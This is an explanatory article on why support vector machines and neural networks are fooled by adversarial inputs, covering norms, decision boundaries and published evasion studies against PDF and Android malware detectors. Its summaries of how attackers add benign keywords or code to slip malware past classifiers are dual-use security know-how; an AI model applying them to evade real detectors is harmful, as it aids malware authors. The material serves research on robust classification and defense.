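# Why support vector machines, fully connected, convolutional and graph neural networks can each be fooled by adversarial inputs

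## Adversarial inputs, decision boundaries and the four kinds of model

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "ship" or "plane" for a photograph. Researchers have found adversarial inputs for classifiers with very different designs. Support vector machines separate two classes with the widest possible gap. In a fully connected neural network, every unit in one layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by combining each node's data with that of its neighbours. All four can be fooled partly because many small changes can add up and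 because training rewards accuracy on typical inputs. The other causes depend on the model's design.

Research on adversarial inputs began with spam filtering. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. In 2013 two groups independently found a more general method, which uses the classifier's derivatives to find the most damaging changes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who were interested in computer security, attacked support vector machines and small neural networks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013). Szegedy and colleagues, who wanted to see what image networks had learned, found that almost invisible changes to a picture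 could alter the network's answer.

### Perturbations, budgets and norms

An adversarial input starts from an input $x$ that the classifier correctly labels $y$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ gives $x' = x + \delta$, which is adversarial if the perturbation stays within a stated budget, $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, the classifier assigns $x'$ to a class other than $y$, and the true label of $x'$ is still $y$.

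The new answer is a mistake only if the true label stays the same. If someone adds enough ink to turn a 3 into an 8, a classifier that switches to 8 is right. No formula can check whether the true label has changed, so experimenters usually set a limit on the change small enough that nobody would dispute the label. *VoteAlign* (2026), which tests ways of detecting attacks on the image classifier CLIP, lets each pixel change by at most 3/255 of the brightness range, or three brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that such a limit describes what the attacker may do but is not a complete theory of what people perceive as similar.

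The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation. Three norms are common. Take an image of three grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, $x = (0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.9)$, and the perturbation $\delta = (0.03,\ -0.04,\ 0)$. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes and gives 0.07. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest single change, 0.04.

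Each norm suits a different kind of edit. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits how much each pixel can change but lets all of them change at once, as rounding does. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justify this choice on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that size. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, so an attacker can make small changes across the whole image or larger ones in one region. Biggio and Roli compare the usual effect of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations to a slight blur. An $\ell_1$ budget favours large changes to a few pixels, which look like grains of salt and pepper. It is also the natural choice for files and emails. If each feature is 1 when a certain word occurs and 0 when it does not,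 the $\ell_1$ norm of a perturbation is the number of words the attacker added or removed. For a graph, the corresponding budget limits the number of links changed.

Perturbation sizes measured in different norms are not directly comparable. An attacker who can change every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by up to 0.25 has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25, but the resulting perturbation can have an $\ell_2$ norm of 7 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 196.

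### Score, decision boundary and robust distance

Most classifiers for two classes compute a real-valued score $f(x)$ and use its sign to choose the class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. With more classes, the model computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between two classes then lies where their scores are equal, and the difference between those scores takes the place of $f$.

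Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, measure robustness at a point by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

$$r(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign} f(x+\delta) \ne \operatorname{sign} f(x).$$

This is the robust distance of $x$. If $x$ is correctly classified and its true label does not change, an adversarial input exists whenever the budget exceeds this distance.

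When the score is linear, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the boundary is flat and the robust distance has an exact formula. In the $\ell_2$ norm it is $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. With weights $w = (1, -2, 2)$ and offset $b = -1.6$, the three-pixel image has a score of 0.3. The weights have length 3, so the boundary is 0.1 away, and the shortest route to it changes the pixels by about $(-0.033,\ 0.067,\ -0.067)$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 5, so the image reaches the boundary when every pixel moves by 0.06 in the direction that lowers the score. In the $\ell_1$ norm the divisor is the largest absolute weight, 2, so changing a single pixel with that absolute weight by 0.15 is enough. In each case, the divisor is the dual of the norm used for the perturbation budget, applied to the weights.

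### The input gradient and the first-order estimate

Neural networks and kernel machines have curved or folded boundaries, and no such formula gives their robust distance. The usual substitute starts from the input gradient $\nabla f(x)$, the list of derivatives of the score with respect to each input coordinate. For a linear classifier it is just $w$. For a network, the procedure that computes derivatives for training, backpropagation, also delivers the input gradient. Near $x$ the score is roughly $f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top \delta$, and setting this to zero gives

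$$r(x) \approx \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_*},$$

where the star marks the dual norm. An input lies close to the boundary if its score is small or if the score is steep there. For several classes, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the same ratio with the difference between two class scores on top and the norm of the difference between their gradients below.

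Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this estimate to build an attack called DeepFool. It replaces the score with its linear approximation, steps to the boundary of that approximation, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the prediction changes. The perturbations are very small, but the procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible one.

The estimate is exact for a linear score but becomes inaccurate when the gradient changes on the way to the boundary. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) measured this error in a 12-layer network trained to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They searched for the nearest boundary point directly with several numerical solvers. For images less than 0.01 from the boundary, the first-order estimate was too low by a factor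 of about 2. For images farther away, it could be too low by a factor of 20 or more, because the score fell much more slowly along the way than the gradient at the starting point suggested. The direction of the gradient was more useful than its length. When they followed that direction until the prediction changed, the distance averaged 1.06 times the shortest distance, although for 7% of the data the path left the range of valid images first. Their network had smooth activation functions and took 200 wavelet coefficients instead of pixels, so the factor of 20 may not carry over to other designs.

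Flat stretches cause the opposite error. Many networks end in a sigmoid, $g = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, which squeezes a raw score $h$ into the range from 0 to 1. Biggio and colleagues show that the gradient of $g$ then contains the factor $g(1-g)$, which almost vanishes when the network is confident. At $g = 0.999$, with the threshold at 0.5, the estimate from $g$ is about 72 times as large as the estimate from $h$, although the boundary is the same. An attack that relies on the vanishing gradient may stall and make the model look robust. Zhao therefore stresses that a failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that exists. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the robust distance. Establishing a lower bound requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

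### The four models

A support vector machine takes a vector of fixed length, for example word counts from an email. In its linear form the score is $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w^\top x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0,$$

where the label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\xi_i$ measures how far training example $i$ intrudes into the gap between the classes, and $C$ sets the price of intrusion. The margin, the distance from the boundary to the edge of the gap, is $1/\|w\|_2$. Only the examples on the edge or inside it, the support vectors, shape the result. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a second-best solution.

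The kernel form replaces the dot product by a similarity function $k$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b,$$

with a weight $\alpha_i$ above zero for the support vectors alone. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\|x - x_i\|_2^2)$, which is near 1 for inputs close to $x_i$ and near 0 for distant ones. A kernel amounts to a dot product in another space, to which it carries the inputs implicitly, as *Support Feature Machines* (2019) explains. The machine is linear in that space and the margin is a distance there. How much of it survives as distance between actual inputs depends on the kernel. Even for a linear machine, a wide margin and a large typical robust distance are separate things: *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) points out that the margin is the smallest distance to the boundary over the training points, while its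 own measure of robustness is the average.

A fully connected network also takes a vector; an image has to become one long list of pixels first. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function. With the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, a layer computes

$$z^{(l+1)} = \max\bigl(0,\ W^{(l)} z^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\bigr), \qquad z^{(0)} = x,$$

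and a last layer without the ReLU produces the scores. As long as the same units stay above zero, the whole network is a linear function of its input. Its boundary therefore consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Training starts from random weights and lowers a loss, a measure of error on labelled examples, by gradient descent: it repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Unlike the problem that a support vector machine solves, this one is not convex, and many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well.

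A convolutional network keeps the image as a grid with one or more colour channels. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch, typically 3 by 3 pixels, and every position uses the same weights. For output channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$,

$$z_c(i,j) = \max\Bigl(0,\ b_c + \sum_{k}\sum_{u,v} w_{c,k}(u,v)\, x_k(i+u,\ j+v)\Bigr),$$

where $k$ runs over the input channels and $(u,v)$ over the patch. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, describe such a network as a sparse version of a fully connected one, with most weights at zero. The sharing of weights cuts the number further. A fully connected layer from a 28-by-28 grey image to an output of the same size has 614,656 weights; a single 3-by-3 filter has 9. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones over larger areas, and a final stage turns them into class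 scores. Gradient descent trains the filters in the same way as it trains a fully connected network.

A graph convolutional network takes a table $X$ with one row of features per node, together with the list of links between the nodes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the layer

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\bigl(\hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\bigr), \qquad H^{(0)} = X, \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

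Here $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link, the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of links per node, including the self-link, and $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ gives each node a weighted sum of its own features and those of its neighbours, a step called message passing. The weight between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their numbers of links, again including self-links. For example, if a paper's only citation link is to a paper with seven citation links, it keeps its own features with weight 0.5 and receives its neighbour's with weight 0.25. Two layers carry information two steps across the graph, so an attacker may be able to change the prediction for a node without altering that node.

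Kipf and Welling tested a two-layer network on Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers in seven subject classes, with 5,429 citation links and 1,433 word features. They trained it by gradient descent on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all. They computed the loss only on these papers, but the network also used the features and links of all the others.

### What the attacker can change and know

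An evasion attack changes an input after training has finished, while a poisoning attack changes the data the model learns from. The two are easy to tell apart for images, because the test image plays no part in training. They are harder to tell apart for a graph neural network such as Kipf and Welling's, because the papers to be classified are already in the citation graph during training. A false citation is poisoning if it is added before training and evasion if it is added afterwards, when the weights are fixed.

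Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this a very strong assumption and says it is made to test a system against the worst case. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no inside knowledge and can only submit inputs and observe the answers; recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. Biggio and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker gathers similar data, trains a substitute model and attacks that, hoping the changed input will transfer, meaning it will also fool the real target.

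Biggio and colleagues argue that a small shift of the threshold easily counters an input that only just crosses the decision boundary, so their attack pushes the score as far to the wrong side as the budget permits. Real attacks can be cruder, as in a study cited by NIST of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had used no optimisation.

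### Test accuracy and worst-case error

Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a classifier gets right. It describes the classifier at those points and leaves their surroundings out. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, draw on a decomposition that makes the omission exact. For attacks of size up to $r$,

$$\text{worst-case error} = \text{ordinary error} + P\bigl(x \text{ is classified correctly, but the prediction changes somewhere within } r\bigr).$$

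Accuracy on a test set estimates the first term but gives no information about the second. Two classifiers can agree on every test image even if the boundary of one runs midway between the classes and the boundary of the other passes very close to the images of one class. Adding random noise to the test images helps little. Goodfellow and colleagues note that noise with zero mean has, on average, no effect on a linear score because its positive and negative effects cancel, whereas an attacker chooses the sign of every change.

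The second term can make up nearly all of the total. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. After they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction for the classifier, the error rose to 99%. That is a large change for this kind of attack, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

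Lower test error doesn't reliably mean a more distant boundary either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the test error of several networks with the average size of the perturbation that DeepFool needed, as a fraction of the size of the image. On handwritten digits, the more accurate network was harder to fool. DeepFool needed 0.20 for a convolutional network with 1% error and 0.11 for a fully connected one with 1.7% error. On CIFAR-10, the more accurate network was easier to fool, as DeepFool needed 0.023 for a network with 11.5% error and 0.030 for one with 22.6% error.

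## A linear support vector machine that detects malicious PDF files

A linear support vector machine is the easiest of the four models to analyse, because its robust distance has an exact formula in every norm. It was also one of the detectors that Biggio and colleagues evaded in one of the first systematic evasion experiments, by adding harmless content to malicious PDF files. It failed despite having the widest possible margin on its training data, which raises the question of what a margin protects against.

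### From the margin to the exact robust distance

For a linear score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary is $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$, as given earlier. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number changes every score but leaves the boundary where it was. This freedom allows a convenient choice of scale, in which the training points nearest to the boundary have a score of $+1$ or $-1$. Their distance is then $1/\|w\|_2$, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest weight vector that satisfies

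$$y_i(w^\top x_i + b) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every training point } i.$$

This is the hard-margin machine, which exists only if a flat boundary can separate the training data without error. The soft-margin machine, the form given earlier, lets points violate the constraint but penalizes violations in proportion to $C$. The resulting weights are a combination of the support vectors, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, in which no $\alpha_i$ exceeds $C$ (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*). The optimization problem doesn't specify which inputs an attacker can change, or how difficult each change would be.

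For other norms, the dual norm does the work. It is defined as the largest score change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w^\top \delta.$$

A perturbation of size $r$ can therefore change the score by up to $r\|w\|_*$ and no more. The prediction flips once this reaches $|f(x)|$, which gives

$$r(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

The divisor under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can change every input at once. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, the attacker does best by changing a single input, so the divisor is the largest absolute weight.

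Two machines with the same $\ell_2$ distance can differ greatly in the other norms. Suppose that both take an input of 784 values, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image, give a certain input a score of 2, and have weight vectors with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1. One machine has a weight of 1/28 on every value, and the other has a weight of 1 on a single value and 0 on the rest. If the values are unbounded, the distances are as follows.

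| Weights | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance | $\ell_1$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/28 on all 784 inputs | 2 | 0.071 | 56 |
| 1 on one input, 0 on the others | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An attacker who can change every input slightly defeats the even machine by changing each one by 0.071, but would have to change the decisive input of the concentrated machine by 2. The concentrated machine is easier to defeat for an attacker who can make only a few large changes, because changing one input by 2 is enough, while the even machine requires a total change of 56. The support vector machine's training problem penalises both weight vectors equally because it measures only their $\ell_2$ norm.

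### Do more inputs make a linear classifier weaker?

The even machine illustrates Goodfellow and colleagues' general explanation of adversarial inputs. If a linear classifier has $n$ inputs and the average absolute weight is $m$, then changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, but the shift grows with $n$, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. This is why their logistic regression failed on nearly all the altered 3s and 7s, almost all of which had originally been within 0.25 of the boundary in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For a linear score, the worst perturbation is also the same for every image of a class, since it depends only on the signs of the weights.

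Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the ordinary score, $w^\top x$, also grows with the number of inputs, so the perturbation's effect need not grow relative to it. They tested this by enlarging the same 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, adding some noise and training a linear support vector machine at each size. Both machines had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was therefore almost the same, 0.16 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

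The experiment refutes the idea that high dimension alone makes a model vulnerable, but small changes to many inputs still add up. Their effect depends on how large the shift they cause is compared with the ordinary score. If the contributions of $n$ inputs have random signs, they partly cancel and their sum typically grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while an attacker who chooses every sign can shift the score in proportion to $n$. Enlarging an image mostly adds near copies of existing pixels, so the score and the shift grow together.

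Tanay and Griffin also built a classification problem that has no adversarial inputs, although each image has 10,000 pixels (100 by 100). The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class learned weights near zero for the noisy half and roughly equal weights for the other half. The shortest path across its decision boundary turns the black half light grey. Further along the same path, that half becomes white and the image belongs to the other class.

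Tanay and Griffin also doubt that the altered 3s and 7s should be called "adversarial", because the changes are plainly visible and, they think, look like an average 3 minus an average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had said that people would not readily see any connection between the pattern and the two digits. The altered digits are still legible, so they meet the definition used here, although the changes are much cruder than the invisible ones that fool large image networks.

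### Adding keywords to malicious PDF files

A PDF file consists of linked objects, which carry keywords such as /Comment or /OpenAction. Criminals can hide malicious code in these objects, and some detectors look for it by counting keywords. Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from a public malware collection and 500 benign ones from the web. They made five random splits of these files, each with 500 for training and 500 for testing, and averaged the results. Each split yielded about 100 keywords, and the detector used each keyword's count as an input, capped at 100 to limit the influence of unusual files.

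An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, because the format lets a file hold successive versions of itself, but removing an object may corrupt the file. In the experiment, the attacker could therefore only increase keyword counts. The limit on added keywords, measured as the $\ell_1$ norm of the change in counts, ranged from 0 to 50. For every detector, Biggio and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, and then measured how many malicious files it missed.

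An attacker with full knowledge of the linear machine could get almost every malicious file through by adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of $C$. The gradient is $w$ at every point, so the keyword that lowers the score most at the start still lowers it most after any number of additions. The attack therefore adds the same keyword repeatedly until its count reaches the cap. In most cases this keyword was /Linearized, which marks a file arranged for fast viewing on the web and occurs mainly in legitimate documents. Counts can only rise, so only keywords with negative weights help the attacker. If the most negative weight is $-v$ and the cap does not intervene, the attack needs $f(x)/v$ additions, rounded up, and sensible weights on the other 99 or so keywords offer no protection. For example, a file with a score of 2 would pass after seven additions of a keyword with weight $-0.3$.

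The attacker with limited knowledge trained a substitute on 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on, and used the detector's outputs as labels. Files altered using the substitute evaded the real detector almost as often as files altered by an attacker with full knowledge. A linear support vector machine is easy to attack this way because the attacker has to find only one large negative weight.

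Biggio and colleagues also attacked a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a neural network with one hidden layer. The kernel machine was somewhat harder to evade than the linear one. The network seemed much more robust, but mainly because vanishing gradients stopped the attack after a few steps.

To get around this, they added a second term to the attack, which pulls the altered file towards regions where benign files are common:

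$$\min_{x'}\; f(x') - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{benign}} k\!\left(\frac{x'-x_i}{h}\right),$$

where $k$ measures similarity to a benign file $x_i$, $n$ is the number of such files, $h$ sets how quickly similarity fades and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. With this term, the attack evaded the kernel machine more often in some settings, and the gain against the neural network was larger still. Against the linear machine it did worse, because the direct route was already the best one.

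To show what the extra term does to an image, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear machine on 100 images of 3s and 7s and changed a 3 until the machine classified it as a 7. The result hardly resembled a 7 without the extra term, but with it the image looked like a mixture of the two digits, so its true label became less certain. A malicious PDF file does not have this problem, because it stays malicious whatever its keyword counts, as long as the harmful code still runs.

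The study used only 1,000 files and one way of representing them. Biggio and colleagues themselves question whether a detector that relies on keyword counts alone can be secure. But the linear machine's weakness follows from its formula, and would remain with a million files unless the additional data happened to produce negative weights closer to zero.

### The case that a wide margin is a form of robustness

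There is a theorem on the side of the margin. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that penalising the length of the weight vector, which is what keeps the margin wide, is the same as preparing for the worst disturbance of the training data. Their result concerns the hinge loss, $\max(0,\ 1 - y f(x))$, which is the amount $\xi$ by which a point intrudes into the margin. Suppose that an adversary may shift each training point $x_i$ by some $\delta_i$, provided that the lengths of all the shifts add up to at most $c$. If no flat boundary separates the data, then for every choice of $w$ and $b$

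$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 \le c}\ \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i(w^\top(x_i - \delta_i) + b)\bigr) \;=\; c\,\|w\|_2 + \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b)\bigr).$$

The left side is the worst loss the adversary can cause, with no penalty on the weights, and the right side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty. An ordinary support vector machine penalises the squared length of the weight vector, but it reaches the same solutions for a suitable choice of $C$.

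The proof first shows that all the shifts together can add at most $c\|w\|_2$ to the loss, because shifting a point by $\delta_i$ raises its loss by at most $\|w\|_2\|\delta_i\|_2$. It then shows that the adversary can reach this limit. Because the data are not separable, at least one point lies on the wrong side of the boundary, and moving it further in the wrong direction always increases its loss. Using the whole budget on that point adds exactly $c\|w\|_2$.

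This gives a precise reason why a penalised classifier tends to tolerate noise, but the protection is much weaker than a malware detector needs. All the training points share one budget. With 500 training files and $c = 5$, the adversary could move a single file by 5 or all of them by 0.01 each. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because giving each of $m$ points its own budget of $c$ allows a total disturbance of $mc$, which can lead to a penalty up to $m$ times as large. They consider this too conservative for noise that does not affect every point in the worst way at once, but a malware author can apply the worst change to every file. The theorem also concerns total loss on the training data, so it does not guarantee that a new file can be moved any particular distance without changing its classification.

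The result also depends on the norm. Xu and colleagues proved it for any norm, with the disturbance measured in the dual of the norm that penalises the weights. The usual $\ell_2$ penalty corresponds to disturbances that are equally likely to be harmful in every direction. When an attacker adds keywords, the disturbance is measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, and the matching penalty is on the largest absolute weight. An ordinary $\ell_2$ margin carries over to other norms to some extent, because the $\ell_1$ distance is never smaller than the $\ell_2$ distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is never smaller than the $\ell_2$ distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. But with 784 inputs, the $\ell_1$ distance can be from 1 to 28 times the $\ell_2$ distance, and an $\ell_2$ penalty does not push it towards the upper end.

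### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Even in the $\ell_2$ norm, a maximum margin can leave most inputs close to the boundary. Tanay and Griffin trace this to directions in which the data hardly vary. For example, suppose the points in a plane have a first coordinate of $-1$ in one class and $+1$ in the other, and a second coordinate of 0 in both. The vertical line through the origin separates the classes and is at a distance of 1 from every point. Tilting this boundary about the origin by an angle $\theta$ of less than 90 degrees keeps every point on the correct side but reduces its distance from the boundary to $\cos\theta$. At 89 degrees, that distance is 0.017.

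The same happens, with a small loss of accuracy, if the data vary a little in the second direction. Tanay and Griffin calculated an example with normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the prediction for only 0.2% of the points but brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary.

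A machine that maximises its margin would choose the upright boundary in the first example, but a few awkward training points can force the boundary to tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black and white half-images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error below 2.5%. They then compared each machine's weight vector with the line that joins the average images of the two classes. The soft-margin machine misclassified some of the noisy images, and its weight vector deviated from that line by about 3 degrees. The hard-margin machine had to classify every training image correctly. It did so by using accidental differences in directions of low variance, which turned its weight vector by 87 degrees. Barely visible perturbations could then fool it. Its boundary was as far as possible from the nearest training points, but its average distance from the training points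 was very small.

On the 3s and 7s, the penalty $C$ controlled the tilt. The weight vector deviated from the line between the class averages by about 4 degrees at $C = 0.00001$ and by about 83 degrees at the highest values of $C$. Test error was lowest at $C = 0.01$. From $C = 0.1$ upwards, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, so the adversarial inputs were strongest when the model overfitted.

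However, a machine with good test accuracy can still be strongly tilted. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, a common step in preparing data, the machine reached a test error of 1.2%, but its weight vector, converted back to ordinary pixels, deviated by about 86 degrees. With whitening, a related method that rescales combinations of pixels, the error was 1.5% and a perturbation of order $10^{-18}$ changed the prediction. The margin was wide in the rescaled space, but rescaling had stretched directions in which the original images hardly vary. Xu and colleagues had written that the same preparation often helps because it amounts to assuming larger noise in the inputs that vary more, but an attacker's changes need not fit that assumption.

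Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that deep networks have a curved version of the same tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial inputs removes this tilt. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation for linear machines, because changing $C$ made no difference in the PDF experiment, where the heaviest negative weight decided the outcome.

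### Spreading the weights in Android malware detectors

An obvious remedy for a single overly large weight is to limit the size of every weight. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) does this for Drebin, a linear support vector machine that detects malicious Android apps. Each input is 1 if an app has a certain feature, such as a permission or a call to a system function, and 0 if it does not. Changing $K$ features can shift the score by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights. Training the modified machine, Sec-SVM, means solving the ordinary soft-margin problem with an upper and lower limit on every weight.

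The researchers used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, kept the 10,000 most informative features and averaged the results over ten runs with 30,000 training apps each. They set the threshold so that 1% of benign apps triggered a false alarm. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the plain SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features, while Sec-SVM's fell to the same level only after fifteen changes. Sec-SVM's largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with about 2.5 for the plain SVM. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the plain SVM.

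Like the even machine with 784 inputs, a machine with evenly spread weights would be fooled by many tiny changes. This does little harm here, because an app either has a permission or doesn't, so an attacker can't change that feature by a tiny amount. A more serious limit is that, after enough additions, a malicious app's list of features looks like a benign app's, and no classifier that works from the list can tell them apart.

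*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) suggests that capping the weights reduces accuracy so little because support vector machines tend to overemphasise a subset of their features. But a cap only raises the number of changes an attacker needs, so an attacker who can make many changes may still succeed. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) used 224,965 apps from Google Play, trained detectors on those from 2021 and updated them every month. They then tried to disguise the malware that the detectors had caught between July 2022 and December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 fragments of code from benign apps, and each fragment could add several features. With full knowledge, the attacker evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM in 100% of cases.

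Adding randomly chosen fragments of benign apps still disguised 66.8% of the malware that Drebin had caught and 68.5% of the malware that Sec-SVM had caught. These fragments carry features with negative weights, so they tend to push the score in the same direction and their effects accumulate, unlike those of random noise on an image.

Herzog and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the way a linear score adds up evidence for and against malice, because enough evidence against can outweigh any amount of evidence for. The first layer of a fully connected network also computes weighted sums, and a network with the same inputs was equally easy to evade when the attacker had full knowledge. If all the weights of a linear machine are zero or positive, adding features can never lower its score. No altered app evaded such a machine, but no feature could count as evidence that an app is benign.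 Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 23.6, compared with 30.5 for Drebin.

Herzog and colleagues lost less accuracy by changing how a detector combines features. Their design, MalSets, converts each feature into a list of numbers, keeps only the largest value at each position and applies non-negative weights to the result. Adding features cannot reduce any of these maximums, so it cannot lower the score. MalSets also let no altered app through and had an F1 score of 38.4, though a version without the restriction on the final weights reached 48.1 when nobody attacked it. The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker who finds a way to remove or disguise malicious features could still lower the score.

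Tests on Windows programs, using detectors other than support vector machines, had mixed results. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers changes that make malicious files look benign and changes that make benign files look malicious. Three of the attack programs made 84% to 97% of benign files look malicious to either MalConv, a neural network, or a detector built from decision trees. By contrast, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that no attack program it tried could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. EMBER, a widely used research model from 2018, was much easier to evade, while leading antivirus products were harder to evade than the rest. High evasion rates against older research models therefore don't reliably show how well current commercial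 products resist attack.

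## A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel

A linear score falls fastest in the same direction everywhere, which is why repeating a single keyword got malicious PDF files past the linear support vector machine. With a Gaussian kernel, the score depends on how close an input is to each support vector, so the direction that lowers it fastest changes from input to input. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a classifier robust or only makes its adversarial inputs harder to find.

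### Distance in feature space and distance between inputs

The Gaussian kernel implicitly maps each input $x$ to a point $\phi(x)$ in a feature space, so that $k(x,z) = \exp(-\gamma\|x-z\|_2^2) = \phi(x)^\top\phi(z)$. The support vector machine maximises its margin in feature space, but an attacker can only move the input. Robustness therefore depends on how far $x$ has to move before $\phi(x)$ crosses the boundary.

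Since $k(x,x) = 1$, every $\phi(x)$ has length 1. If the attacker moves $x$ by an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ to $x'$, the squared distance in feature space is

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|^2 = k(x',x') + k(x,x) - 2k(x',x) = 2 - 2e^{-\gamma r^2}.$$

Suppose that $\phi(x)$ lies at a distance $m$ from the boundary. The prediction cannot change until $\phi(x)$ has moved at least that far, so $2 - 2e^{-\gamma r^2} \ge m^2$, which gives

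$$r \ge \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1 - m^2/2)}{\gamma}}.$$

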